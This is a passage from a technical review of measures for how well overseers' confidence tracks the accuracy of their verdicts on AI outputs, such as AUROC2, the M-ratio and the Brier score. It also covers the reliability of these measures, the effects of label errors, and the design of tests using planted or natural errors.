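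The repair leaves AUROC2 unchanged only if the tester applies the same relabelling to every verdict. If the tester changes Reviewer A's uniform 86% to 64% for rejections and 92% for acceptances, AUROC2 rises from 0.5 to 0.70, although A has supplied no new information about any individual verdict. The increase comes from the tester's knowledge that A's acceptances are right more often than its rejections. This adjustment could be useful in practice, but the tester should not credit the increase to A's self-knowledge.

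People's calibration can also change while their discrimination stays much the same. In the main experiment of *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They practised with one of three versions of a classifier's output and then worked without it. Only the group that saw the original, overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, with the reliability term falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution rose by 0.010, but not credibly more than in the other groups. These participants seem to have become less certain in general without learning which cells were hard, although the data do not rule out a small extra gain in discrimination.

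Confidence can also rise without becoming more informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people estimated the probability that a language model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was.

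### What each property is good for

An employer who can recheck only a fixed number of verdicts needs discrimination. A senior reviewer who rechecks the 100 verdicts in which Reviewer E is less confident will find 24 of the 28 mistakes. Reviewer A's confidence is uninformative, so rechecking 100 of A's verdicts will find only 14 mistakes on average. Relabelling changes neither result.

When discrimination is only moderate, screening out wrong answers can mean losing many right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a simulation of a well-calibrated language model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an area under the curve of 0.71, the same as Reviewer E's. To cut the error rate among its remaining answers to 5% by withholding the least confident ones, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an area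 under the curve of 0.85 it still lost about 28% of them, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Better calibration would not have reduced the loss, because the model was already well calibrated.

Calibration is essential when someone has to decide whether a particular verdict is worth rechecking. Suppose a mistake costs €1,000 and a recheck, which always finds the mistake, costs €50. A recheck is then worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 5%. An employer who believes Reviewer E's 86% will recheck those verdicts because of the apparent 14% risk, as well as the less confident ones, spending €10,000 in total. The true risk for the more confident half is 4%, so rechecking it costs €5,000 and prevents only €4,000 of harm. With the relabelled figures, the employer would recheck only the less confident half, and rechecks and remaining mistakes would cost €9,000 in total.

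The reviewer who says 100% or 99% is a more extreme case. An employer who takes the 99% at face value will recheck nothing and lose €28,000. An employer who knows that this reviewer's "99%" means "wrong" can remove every mistake with 28 rechecks, for €1,400. Reviewer A's perfectly calibrated 86% leads the employer to recheck everything, for €10,000. Good discrimination can therefore save a lot of money, but when people act on the stated figures, the saving also depends on calibration. Learning what a reviewer's figures mean requires past verdicts with reference labels, and a relabelling that worked on one mix of outputs may fail on another.

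### Why a good Brier score is not enough

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, rewards honest probabilities, and is a reasonable summary for someone who will use the stated probabilities exactly as they are. But reporting it alone can hide differences in discrimination. Reviewer E and the reviewer who always says 86% have the same accuracy and the same Brier score, 0.1204, even though only E can direct a senior colleague to most of the mistakes. Their scores match because E's resolution of 0.01 exactly offsets a calibration error of 0.01, while the other reviewer's resolution and calibration error are both zero.

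The reviewer who identifies every mistake has the worst Brier score in the table, at 0.137. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, and this reviewer's forecasts don't meet that condition. Calling them useless is fair if someone takes the reviewer's stated probabilities literally, but misleading if they can relabel them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on language models, also criticizes both the Brier score and ECE for mixing discrimination with the general level of confidence.

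Reporting the three parts separately solves most of this problem, but two overseers can still score the same on every part and differ in usefulness. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example in which half of the cases are positive. One judge is certain, and right, in a third of cases and says 50% in the rest. Another always says about 21% or 79%. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.083. The first judge is more useful if intervening is worthwhile above a probability of 25%, but the second is more useful if the threshold is 50%. A tester who knows how bad each kind of error is should also calculate the expected loss at the relevant threshold.

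### A low M-ratio is not overconfidence

The M-ratio does not measure calibration, although people sometimes describe it that way. The procedure for fitting meta-d' adjusts the confidence cut-offs freely to match the ratings, and it never uses the percentages attached to those ratings. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal for testing people who judge debates between AI systems, nevertheless labels a ratio of 1 "optimal calibration" and treats a ratio below 0.4 as a possible sign of systematic overconfidence.

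In the earlier example, the reviewer with a d' of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.75 was sure of 65% of their right verdicts and 30% of their wrong ones. They are right 84% of the time. If "sure" means 99% and "unsure" means 95%, their average confidence is 97% and they are overconfident. If "sure" means 70% and "unsure" means 55%, their average confidence is 64% and they are underconfident. The M-ratio is 0.75 in both cases.

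Poor calibration and weak discrimination are easy to confuse because people with weak discrimination who use a wide range of percentages will be overconfident at the top of the scale. They will also tend to be underconfident at the bottom, so their average confidence may be accurate. The two problems also have different remedies. An overconfident overseer may only need to learn how often they have been right at each percentage. An overseer with a low M-ratio gives confidence ratings that leave out some of the evidence behind their verdicts, and relabelling the ratings cannot restore it.

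## How well the confidence measures hold up

Researchers have mostly chosen confidence measures on theoretical grounds. The M-ratio became the standard because, in theory, it removes the influence of task difficulty, people's bias toward one answer, and their tendency to say they are "sure". Rahnev tested 17 measures on data from real people and concluded that the M-ratio is still the best default, although its faults matter a good deal when testing overseers.

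### Rahnev's test of 17 measures

Five of the 17 measures are unadjusted: meta-d', AUROC2, gamma, phi and the confidence difference. Ten more are the ratio and difference versions of those five, including the M-ratio, and the last two are meta-noise and meta-uncertainty.

The data came from six datasets in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people make decisions and rate their confidence. In all six, people chose between two answers about something they saw, such as whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os. The smallest dataset had 10 people who made 4,900 decisions each, and the largest had 484 people who made 210 each.

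Rahnev excluded anyone who was right less than 60% or more than 95% of the time, and anyone who gave the same answer or the same confidence rating in more than 85% of decisions. This removed only 58 of 1,091 people, but the results now describe only people who use both answers fairly often. Overseers who see few flaws may not do so.

To check that the measures respond to what they are supposed to measure, Rahnev altered the confidence ratings for 2%, 4% or 6% of decisions, lowering the rating by one point if the decision was right and raising it by one point if it was wrong. All 17 scores got worse. In one dataset, the average meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98 with 2% of ratings altered and to 0.72 with 6%.

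He then compared each drop with the measure's ordinary variation from one batch of decisions to the next. With 2% of ratings altered, the average drop was 0.35 standard deviations in batches of 50 decisions and 1.04 in batches of 400, so a small loss of self-knowledge would be hard to detect in a short test. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, and meta-uncertainty was a little over half as precise as those.

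This test shows that the measures respond to how informative confidence is, but not whether they also respond to other things. Rahnev therefore also compared the measures' scores on easy and hard items in three datasets. The table gives the average change from hard to easy items, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| | Unadjusted | Ratio version | Difference version |
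|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| Phi | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| Confidence difference | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 |

The unadjusted measures rose so steeply as items got easier that a team with easier outputs would almost always seem better at judging its own accuracy. The ratios removed most of this effect but overcorrected slightly, giving lower scores on easier items. The difference versions overcorrected in every dataset, and Rahnev concludes that they fail at their main purpose. Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty depended only weakly on difficulty, with effects of 0.29 and 0.06 in opposite directions.

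Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains why subtracting d' from meta-d' fails. Someone who picks confidence ratings at random has a meta-d' of about 0 on any task. The difference is then about −1 on a task where their d' is 1 and about −3 on a task where it is 3, although their confidence is equally useless on both.

Guggenmos also examined the M-ratio in a much larger part of the Confidence Database. It fell by about 0.08 for every one-point rise in d' (a typical M-ratio is 0.8). He calculated d' from half of each person's decisions and the M-ratio from the other half, because otherwise a d' that came out too high by chance would also make the M-ratio too low and create a false correlation. The estimates from the hierarchical method, HMeta-d, fell more than twice as fast, by 0.19. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed the linear trend, but a weak negative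 correlation remained when he pooled everyone's data.

Part of the link could be real. Guggenmos notes that people who put more attention into the task may have less left for judging their own answers. But people who are good at the task could instead be better judges of themselves, in which case the measured decline understates the fault in the M-ratio.

The other two influences that the M-ratio is supposed to remove are harder to assess. Rahnev regrouped people's confidence ratings to imitate a general tendency towards high or low confidence. When ratings moved upwards, AUROC2 rose by 0.51 standard deviations, though in theory it should not depend on this tendency, and the M-ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations. He found that the tendency to favour one answer had no significant effect on any measure, but the evidence came from 10 people who used only two confidence grades. The experimenters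 shifted these people's criteria by making one answer correct in up to 75% of cases or worth twice as many points. An overseer who expects one output in fifty to be flawed may have a far more extreme criterion.

### Why the M-ratio is poor at ranking people

A score is useful for choosing between overseers only if each person gets roughly the same score when tested again. Rahnev checked this using split-half reliability, which is the correlation between a person's scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered decisions, and test-retest reliability, which compares scores from different days. The only dataset suitable for measuring test-retest reliability had 70 people who did the same task on six days.

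| Decisions used for each score | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half, average of all 17 measures | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Test-retest, M-ratio | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Test-retest, confidence difference | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The split-half figures look reassuring from 100 decisions upwards, but the jump from 0.42 to 0.86 is surprisingly large. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, doubling the decisions should raise a reliability of 0.42 to only about 0.60. Guggenmos found split-half correlations of 0.6 or less for the M-ratio with fewer than 400 decisions, and about 0.7 with 400 to 600. Rahnev suggests that many of the datasets Guggenmos used mixed different conditions, which made the scores less reliable. Tests of overseers will probably mix conditions too, so it seems safer to treat 100 decisions as a minimum.

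Test-retest reliability is much lower. With 400 decisions a day, none of the adjusted or model-based measures reached 0.5. The unadjusted measures did better, but they depend heavily on d', which had a test-retest reliability of 0.84. They may therefore be stable only because people's ability at the task is stable.

A reliability of 0.42 means that only about 42% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people. Suppose an employer tests two overseers on Monday and again on Thursday. If scores are normally distributed, the overseer with the higher M-ratio on Monday will also have the higher M-ratio on Thursday about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

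Low reliability does less harm when a test compares the same people's average scores under two conditions. Suppose 40 overseers use an old interface on one day and a new one on another, in random order, and their M-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3 on any given day. With a reliability of 0.42, one person's score will typically change by about 0.32 between the days by chance alone. The typical error in the average change across all 40 people is only 0.05. If the new interface raises the M-ratio by 0.15, the tester can detect the average improvement but not tell which overseers improved.

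Rahnev adds that reliability depends on how much people differ as well as on how precisely the test measures them. If all overseers had nearly the same M-ratio, even a precise test would rank them unreliably, but it could still show a difference between interfaces.

Low reliability is a problem for studying what makes a good overseer, as it is for ranking overseers. If the true correlation between experience and the M-ratio were 0.3, and researchers measured experience perfectly, an M-ratio reliability of 0.42 would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.19. Researchers would then need roughly 205 overseers instead of 85 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

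Confidence measures seem to be more reliable when people answer correctly more often and when they give their answer and confidence together. In simulations by Guggenmos, 400 to 600 decisions gave a reliability of about 0.8 when people were right 80% of the time, but only about 0.4 when they were right 60% of the time. In the real datasets, the average split-half reliability was 0.83 in studies where people gave their answer and confidence together and 0.51 where they rated confidence afterwards. Those studies differed in other ways too, but asking for both at once adds very little work for the tester.

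### Does the M-ratio depend on the right theory of confidence?

A better formula might fix the dependence on difficulty, but Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2023) raise a more fundamental objection. In *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*, they argue that the M-ratio controls for task performance only if people form their confidence in one particular way. Rausch and Hellmann, in *Why we no longer trust in default measures of metacognitive efficiency*, identify that way as the independent truncated Gaussian model.

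In this model, the overseer reaches a verdict from one sample of evidence and then draws a fresh sample to set their confidence. The fresh sample comes from bell curves that are meta-d' apart, but it can't contradict the verdict. If the overseer rejected the output, for example, the part of each curve below the verdict cut-off is removed. The software fits these truncated curves when it calculates meta-d', so the M-ratio describes such an overseer correctly at any level of difficulty.

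People may well form confidence differently. Guggenmos simulated people who calculate how likely they are to be right and then report it with random error. He kept the size of the error constant, but the M-ratio still changed with difficulty, falling towards zero as performance approached chance and declining slightly once d' rose above about 2.

A reviewer's M-ratio can fall sharply just because they use the word "sure" more strictly. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 3 and a criterion of 0. On one verdict in five they click "sure" or "unsure" at random, and on the rest they base their confidence on all the evidence behind the verdict. If they say "sure" on those remaining verdicts whenever the evidence is more than 1 unit from the cut-off, their M-ratio is 0.76. If they wait until it is more than 2 units away, their M-ratio is 0.45, even though they click at random just as often.

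Defenders of the M-ratio can answer that the distortion is small in practice. Rahnev found an average effect of difficulty of only −0.18 standard deviations, and Rausch and Zehetleitner (2023) accept in *Evaluating false positive rates of standard and hierarchical measures of metacognitive accuracy* that the measured correlation with performance is very small. They can also point out that every alternative has its own problems. Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty assume particular models of confidence too, and researchers don't agree on which model is right. Rahnev expects model-based measures to replace the M-ratio eventually, but found none that is clearly better today.

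These answers justify using the M-ratio as a rough correction when overseers differ in accuracy, but not reading it as the exact share of evidence that informs a person's confidence. Rahnev warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means lost information or one above 1 means extra information. The supporting data also come entirely from simple visual tasks, and people may form confidence about a legal brief differently.

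In the conference abstract *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (2026), Knecht, Franz and Meyen propose to apply Rahnev's tests to measures such as meta-I, but they report no results. Meta-I doesn't assume bell curves, so it might avoid part of the objection.

### What a change in the score can mean

Even a perfect correction for difficulty would not explain why confidence and accuracy go together. Paulewicz, Siedlecka and Koculak (2020), in *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition*, point out that people use their sense of certainty to guide their work as well as to rate their confidence. A code reviewer who feels unsure may run another test, which changes both the verdict and the confidence. If a training course raises the reviewer's M-ratio, the reviewer may have become better at noticing doubt or better at acting on it. Random assignment can show that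 the course caused the change, but not which skill improved.

Researchers often try to solve such problems by comparing people with the same accuracy. Paulewicz and colleagues argue that this can introduce a new bias. Suppose accuracy depends on knowledge and careful checking, and the two are unrelated among overseers in general. Among overseers who are right 86% of the time, those with less knowledge will tend to be more careful, because otherwise they would probably have scored lower. If careful checking also makes confidence more informative, knowledge will appear to harm self-awareness even though it has no effect.

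Adjusting the difficulty of the outputs until two groups have the same accuracy doesn't ensure that their confidence measures are comparable, because the groups then judge different outputs, and the outputs themselves may affect confidence. Signal detection theory doesn't solve this problem either, because its measures use the same records of labels, verdicts and ratings as the simpler measures.

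How much this matters depends on the question. An employer can check whether "unsure" verdicts contain most of the mistakes without knowing why they do, but a researcher who claims that a training course improved people's insight into their own thinking needs to know the reason.

### Mixing easy and hard items

AI outputs vary in how hard they are to check, and this variation alone can raise a confidence score, as it did for Reviewer D. The same effect can occur in less extreme cases.

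Mixing easy and hard items can raise a reviewer's M-ratio above 1, which makes them seem to know more than their verdicts reveal. Suppose a reviewer with a criterion of 0 has a d' of 3 on short pieces of code and 1 on long ones, and uses all the available evidence when rating confidence. Their M-ratio is 1 when they are tested on either kind alone. When they are tested on equal numbers of both, their overall d' is 1.77. If they take the length of the code into account and say "sure" when they are at least about 82% likely to be right, their M-ratio is 1.26.

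The inflation is a problem mainly because it may differ between people, as Guggenmos explains. Many experiments use a staircase procedure, which makes the task harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones to keep accuracy near a target. People whose concentration varies will cause larger swings in difficulty, so they may get higher scores than people who concentrate steadily. In oversight, a team that receives a wider range of outputs would have the same unearned advantage.

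Rahnev recommends a single level of difficulty where possible. Where it isn't, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty allow the tester to include several known levels in the model and still calculate one score per person. (The choice of outputs also affects d' itself, which the next section covers.)

### False alarms in the statistics

A sound measure can still mislead if researchers analyse it badly. Rausch and Zehetleitner ran 5,000 simulated experiments to see how often common analyses find a difference that doesn't exist. For each experiment, they picked one of 46 real datasets and built two groups by drawing people and decisions at random from the same pool. Any difference between the groups was therefore due to chance, and a test at the usual 5% level should have found a significant difference about 5% of the time.

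| Analysis | Share of experiments with a false difference between groups |
|---|---|
| AUROC2, t-test | 4.7% |
| Gamma, t-test | 4.7% |
| Meta-d', t-test | 4.6% |
| M-ratio, t-test | 4.1% |
| Logarithm of M-ratio, t-test | 5.3% |
| M-ratio, rank-based test | 5.0% |
| HMeta-d, groups fitted separately | 6.7% |
| HMeta-d, with a prior on the difference between groups | 4.5% |
| Logistic regression with random slopes | 4.7% |
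| Logistic regression without random slopes | 29.5% |

Most of the analyses have a false-positive rate close to 5%. The plain t-test on the M-ratio is slightly too conservative, because extreme ratios make real differences harder to detect. Using the logarithms or ranks of the ratios solves this. Fitting HMeta-d separately to each group pulls each person's estimate towards their own group's average, which exaggerates the difference between groups. Rausch and Zehetleitner recommend placing the prior on that difference instead.

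Logistic regression predicts whether each verdict is right from the confidence attached to it, and a steeper slope means more informative confidence. Without random slopes, the model assumes that everyone in a group has the same slope. If one group happens to include a few unusually self-aware people, the analysis treats their hundreds of verdicts as strong evidence about the whole group, and collecting more verdicts from each person makes a false result more likely. Rausch and Zehetleitner related confidence to a random number assigned to each person, as a study might do with years of experience. The false-positive rate was 29.9% without random slopes and 5.4% with them.

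Researchers can also produce false results by trying several measures and reporting only the one that shows an effect. The measures agree with one another only moderately, so choosing between two raised the rate of false results to about 8%, and choosing among nine raised it to 17% or 18%. Testing more people didn't lower it. Rahnev advises using several measures, which is a sensible way to check whether a result holds up, provided researchers name the main one before they see the data.

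### When there are too few mistakes

All of these measures require some wrong verdicts to compare with the right ones. If an overseer gets every verdict right, there are no pairs to compare, and AUROC2 is undefined.

AUROC2 cannot be calculated for people whose answers are all right or all wrong, which can exclude a large share of a study's participants. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether feedback on how people used an AI assistant helped them learn to calculate with fractions. At the end, 704 people answered six questions without help and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers had to leave 303 of them (43%) out of the AUROC2 analysis for this reason.

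The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but whether people stayed in the analysis depended partly on how well they did. In the group with the lowest test scores, 35% dropped out of the analysis, compared with 44% to 46% in the other four. The researchers found no significant difference in AUROC2, but the individual scores were too crude to reveal much, since a person with five right answers and one wrong one provides only five right-wrong pairs to compare.

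The same thing happens with AI models. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), Nazzal asked several models to decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer-type or depression-related problems. GPT-5.5 was right in all 108 scored cases, so its AUROC2 could not be calculated. Its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence, though results without errors may not reveal anything more about its confidence. Nazzal concludes that stronger models need to be tested on harder cases.

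Scores based on very few mistakes are hardly more trustworthy. A much weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC2 of 0.88, but it made only about seven mistakes. If one of those mistakes had received the highest confidence instead of the lowest, AUROC2 would have changed by 0.14. The model's M-ratio was only 0.31, a result Nazzal treats as exploratory.

Competent overseers will often be in this position. Someone who is right 98% of the time makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts. If 2% of outputs are flawed and the overseer catches 70% of them, only six of the 20 mistakes are flawed outputs that they accepted, and those six are where low confidence is most needed as a warning.

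### Which measures to use for what

An employer can use AUROC2, together with the share of right verdicts at each confidence grade, to check whether an overseer's doubts can guide rechecking. AUROC2 rises when the work is easy, but this is acceptable here because the employer wants to know how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones in this particular work. The test outputs must be about as hard and as varied as the real ones, and the overseer must make enough mistakes for a reliable estimate.

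The logarithm of the M-ratio is a reasonable choice for comparing two interfaces or training methods, with the same overseers in both conditions if possible and at least 100 verdicts per person in each condition. If accuracy differs between the conditions or groups, the unadjusted measures will give misleading results, and the difference versions should not replace them. Rahnev suggests confirming the result with meta-uncertainty, which errs in the opposite direction from the M-ratio when difficulty changes, or with meta-noise if people differ in how readily they say "sure".

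When d' is below about 1, the M-ratio is too unstable to rely on, and Rahnev recommends looking at both the unadjusted and the difference versions. Difficulty pushes these two in opposite directions, so a change that appears in both is more believable.

No adjusted measure is yet good enough to certify or rank individual overseers from one session. If the test-retest reliability of 0.42 holds for oversight, an employer would have to average the M-ratio over about six sessions of 400 verdicts each to reach a reliability of 0.8.

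## What the choice of test items does to the result

All the measures described so far compare an overseer's verdicts or confidence with reference labels on a particular set of outputs. The same person would get a different d' on a different set, or with different labels for the same set. The size of the set and the share of it that is flawed also matter.

### Where reference labels come from

Testers can most easily know where the flaws are by planting them. They take outputs that seem sound, insert errors into some of them, and count how many of those errors the overseer catches. Errors the AI made itself are more realistic, but someone has to find them before they can be used in a test.

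*To Err Is Human* (2025) used both planted and natural mistakes to test an AI overseer that looks for errors in published AI papers. The overseer found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also flagged 316 possible natural mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. The planted mistakes give a hit rate, but only for that mix of mistakes, because the overseer caught 67% of those in formulas and 54% of those in cross-references. The natural mistakes show how often its flags are correct, but not how many mistakes it missed. If it also caught 60% of the natural mistakes, the papers contained about 440, and the researchers never saw about 175 of them.

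Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is likely when people check whether two photographs show the same person. In several earlier experiments, researchers assigned the machine's answers at random. But people and real face recognition systems tend to struggle with the same pairs, so a real system's mistakes will often be ones people would make too.

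Mueller and colleagues used the output of a real system. The system judged all 160 pairs correctly, so there were no machine errors to catch, and the experiment could show only how often people overturned right answers. With a very accurate AI system, a tester may need thousands of outputs to collect a few dozen natural errors. Planting errors also makes the results easier to interpret, as Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. The items that a real system gets wrong may differ in other ways from those it gets right, which makes it hard to tell what an overseer was responding to.

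When experts supply the labels, the test can contain only flaws that experts can see. Testers also tend to drop items on which the labellers disagree. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, had people classify galaxy images and removed every image on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators agreed. Removing such images makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also makes the test easier than the work it is meant to represent.

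Machines can check some outputs directly. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI overseer checked drafts of company financial figures, and looking up the official filing settled whether each figure was right. Tests can do the same for code, and proof checkers for mathematics. Labels made this way are consistent and easy to produce, but they cover only what the machine checks. A function can pass all its tests and still not do what the customer wanted. Human overseers are also least needed for the errors that a machine can find, so a high d' on those errors may be weak evidence that overseers can catch others.

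Later events can settle what experts dispute, such as whether a patient had the disease. In many settings, however, the outcome is known only for accepted outputs. If an overseer rejects an AI system's recommendation to grant a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the overseer's false alarms go undetected. A sound decision can also turn out badly through bad luck. For court decisions, there may be no independent answer. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the only way to assess the outcome of one legal procedure is through another legal procedure. A tester who uses appeal rulings as labels is measuring agreement with the appeal court.

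To study overseers who know less than the AI, testers can use questions that the overseers can't answer but experts can. For example, medical students could check diagnoses that specialists have labelled. This works only if the overseers lack the relevant knowledge. *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple methods had seemed to help people check more capable models. The people probably succeeded partly because they knew things that the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

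If an AI system's work is too hard for anyone to check, no expert can label it, and outcomes may take years to appear. Testers can still plant errors, but only errors someone could think of, and they can't be sure the original work was sound. Machine checks still work where the task has a formal answer. For other tasks, testers must measure overseers on easier work and extrapolate, without labels to show how quickly d' falls as the work gets harder.

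### What wrong labels do

A few wrong labels can make good overseers look much worse. Suppose 40 of the usual 200 outputs are flawed, and 5% of each kind are mislabelled, so that two flawed outputs are labelled "sound" and eight sound ones are labelled "flawed". An overseer who never makes a mistake rejects the 40 outputs that are really flawed. Scored against the labels, this overseer rejects 38 of 46 flawed outputs (83%) and 2 of 154 sound ones (1.3%), which gives a d' of 3.17 instead of the infinite d' that correct labels would give.

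| | d' with correct labels | Expected d' with 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Reviewer C | 2.32 | 1.73 |
| Perfect overseer | Infinite | 3.17 |

The errors also halve the gap between Reviewers A and C, from 0.51 to 0.25. They distort results more when flaws are rare. If 2% of 1,000 outputs are flawed, the same rate of label error means that 19 flawed outputs and 49 sound ones are labeled "flawed". The perfect overseer's hit rate then appears to be 28%, and their d' falls to 2.5.

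These figures assume that the label errors are random. If the labellers and the overseer miss the same flaws, the errors raise d' instead. The version of Reviewer A who always catches two-thirds of the flaws can't tell the rest from sound work. If the labellers can't either, they will label the remaining third sound, and the reviewer will appear to catch every flaw while about 12 of the 40 get through.

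Label errors can also differ between the people or systems being compared, which can reverse their ranking. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used 224,000 trials to measure how informative four language models' confidence was about their own answers to factual questions. A program marked each answer by comparing it with a list of accepted ones. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was, without exception.

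Cacioli then compared the program's marks with human judgements of 1,200 answers. The program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. This was mainly because it failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences, and some models were wordier than others. On the larger of the two sets of questions, better marking raised the accuracy of the model Mistral from 43% to 56%. With the original marks, Mistral's confidence removed 33% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were right, the most of the four models. With the new marks, it removed 21%, the third most. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy and the informativeness of their confidence weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on this set and vanished on the smaller one.

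On the larger set, Gemma-2 had the least informative confidence both before and after the correction, but on the smaller set, Mistral fell from first place to last. Of the answers that the improved program still marks wrong, 18.4% are right, and this share varies between models by a factor of 2.4. With only four models, a little more relabelling could change the order again. A test of human overseers would face the same problem if, for example, one team's outputs were labelled by stricter experts than another's.

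### How much d' varies by chance

Even with perfect labels, another 200 outputs of the same kind would give Reviewer A a somewhat different score. The standard error describes the typical size of such chance differences. For d' it is approximately

SE(d') = √{ H(1 − H) / [n_f × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n_s × φ(z(F))²] }

where n_f and n_s are the numbers of flawed and sound outputs, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the given point. For Reviewer A, the 40 flawed outputs contribute 0.043 to the sum under the root and the 160 sound ones contribute 0.018, so the standard error is 0.25. A 95% confidence interval for A's d' runs from about 1.3 to 2.3.

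Reviewer C's standard error is 0.30. C's d' is 0.51 higher than A's, but the standard error of the difference is √(0.25² + 0.30²), or 0.39, and the 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 1.27, so the test doesn't show that C is better than A. This calculation treats the reviewers' results as independent, although they judged the same outputs. If C caught every flaw that A caught and raised every false alarm that A raised, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.26 and the result would be borderline. Without such overlap, each reviewer would need to judge about 900 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

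Testers like to include many flawed outputs because these contribute most of the uncertainty. If half of the 200 outputs were flawed, the standard error of the difference would be 0.32 instead of 0.39. If only 2% were flawed, the set would contain four flawed outputs, and Reviewer A's standard error would be roughly 0.7. Reducing it to 0.25 again with 2% flawed would take nearly 1,500 outputs.

### Rates of 0 and 100%

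The formula for d' gives no finite value when an overseer catches every flaw or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy is to count half a mistake. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version, which replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of outputs behind the rate. Another version adds half a rejection and half an acceptance to the counts for each kind of output, even when no rate is 0 or 1. Rausch and Zehetleitner do this when they fit meta-d', and spread each half evenly over the confidence grades.

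For a reviewer with a perfect record on 40 flawed and 160 sound outputs, both versions give a d' of about 5.0. But using half a mistake is a convention. A tenth would give 6.0, and there is no way to tell from the data which is better.

The corrected score also depends on the length of the test. A perfect record gives a d' of 3.9 on 20 flawed and 20 sound outputs and 5.6 on 200 of each. Someone who misjudges two outputs of each kind on the longer test gets 4.7, which is higher than the score for a perfect record on the shorter one. Near the ceiling, it is more informative to report the counts and say that d' is too high to measure with this test.

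At the other extreme, the correction can credit an overseer with an ability they do not have. The person who approves all 200 outputs without reading them has a hit rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 0. The first version of the correction replaces these with 1/80 and 1/320, giving a d' of 0.49. This apparent sensitivity arises only because there are fewer flawed outputs than sound ones. It disappears if the tester uses equal numbers of each, or adds to the counts in proportion to the number of outputs (for example, 0.2 for the flawed outputs and 0.8 for the sound ones).

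### Outputs are a sample too

Researchers routinely treat the people in a study as a sample from a larger population but often forget that the outputs are a sample too. If 50 overseers judge the same ten flawed outputs, the study has 500 verdicts on only ten flaws. If the share of overseers who catch a flaw varies between flaws with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average hit rate will vary between sets of ten flaws with a standard deviation of about 8 points, even if the study tests 5,000 overseers.

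Real items vary widely in difficulty. When Mueller and colleagues tried out their 160 pairs of faces on 30 people, accuracy on individual pairs ranged from 23% to 97%. Only 16 of the pairs showed two different people, so a few unusually good lookalikes could have made everyone seem worse at spotting impostors.

Ignoring this can produce false findings. Suppose a test contains one output that fools nearly everyone and makes them feel certain. It will lower every overseer's score for how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. An analysis that computes one score per person and then compares those scores will treat this as dozens of independent pieces of evidence, although it all comes from one output. In simulations by Murayama and colleagues in 2014, which Rausch and Zehetleitner describe, differences between items inflated the false-positive rate of gamma correlations computed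 in this way. A regression that allowed for both people and items kept the rate close to where it should be. (The largely reassuring false-positive rates that Rausch and Zehetleitner found for confidence measures come from resampling people and decisions, not items.)

The same kind of regression works for d'. Let x be ½ for a flawed output and −½ for a sound one. The two equations of signal detection theory then become one:

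z(probability of rejection) = −c + d' × x

A model with crossed random effects adds terms for the individual overseer i and the individual output j:

z(probability of rejection) = −(c + c_i) + (d' + d_i) × x + w_j

Here c_i and d_i are this overseer's differences from the average criterion and sensitivity, and w_j is how suspicious this output looks compared with others with the same label. The effects are "crossed" because each overseer can judge many outputs and many overseers can judge each output. The model's standard errors account for the uncertainty in generalizing to new overseers and new outputs, so they are usually larger, as they should be.

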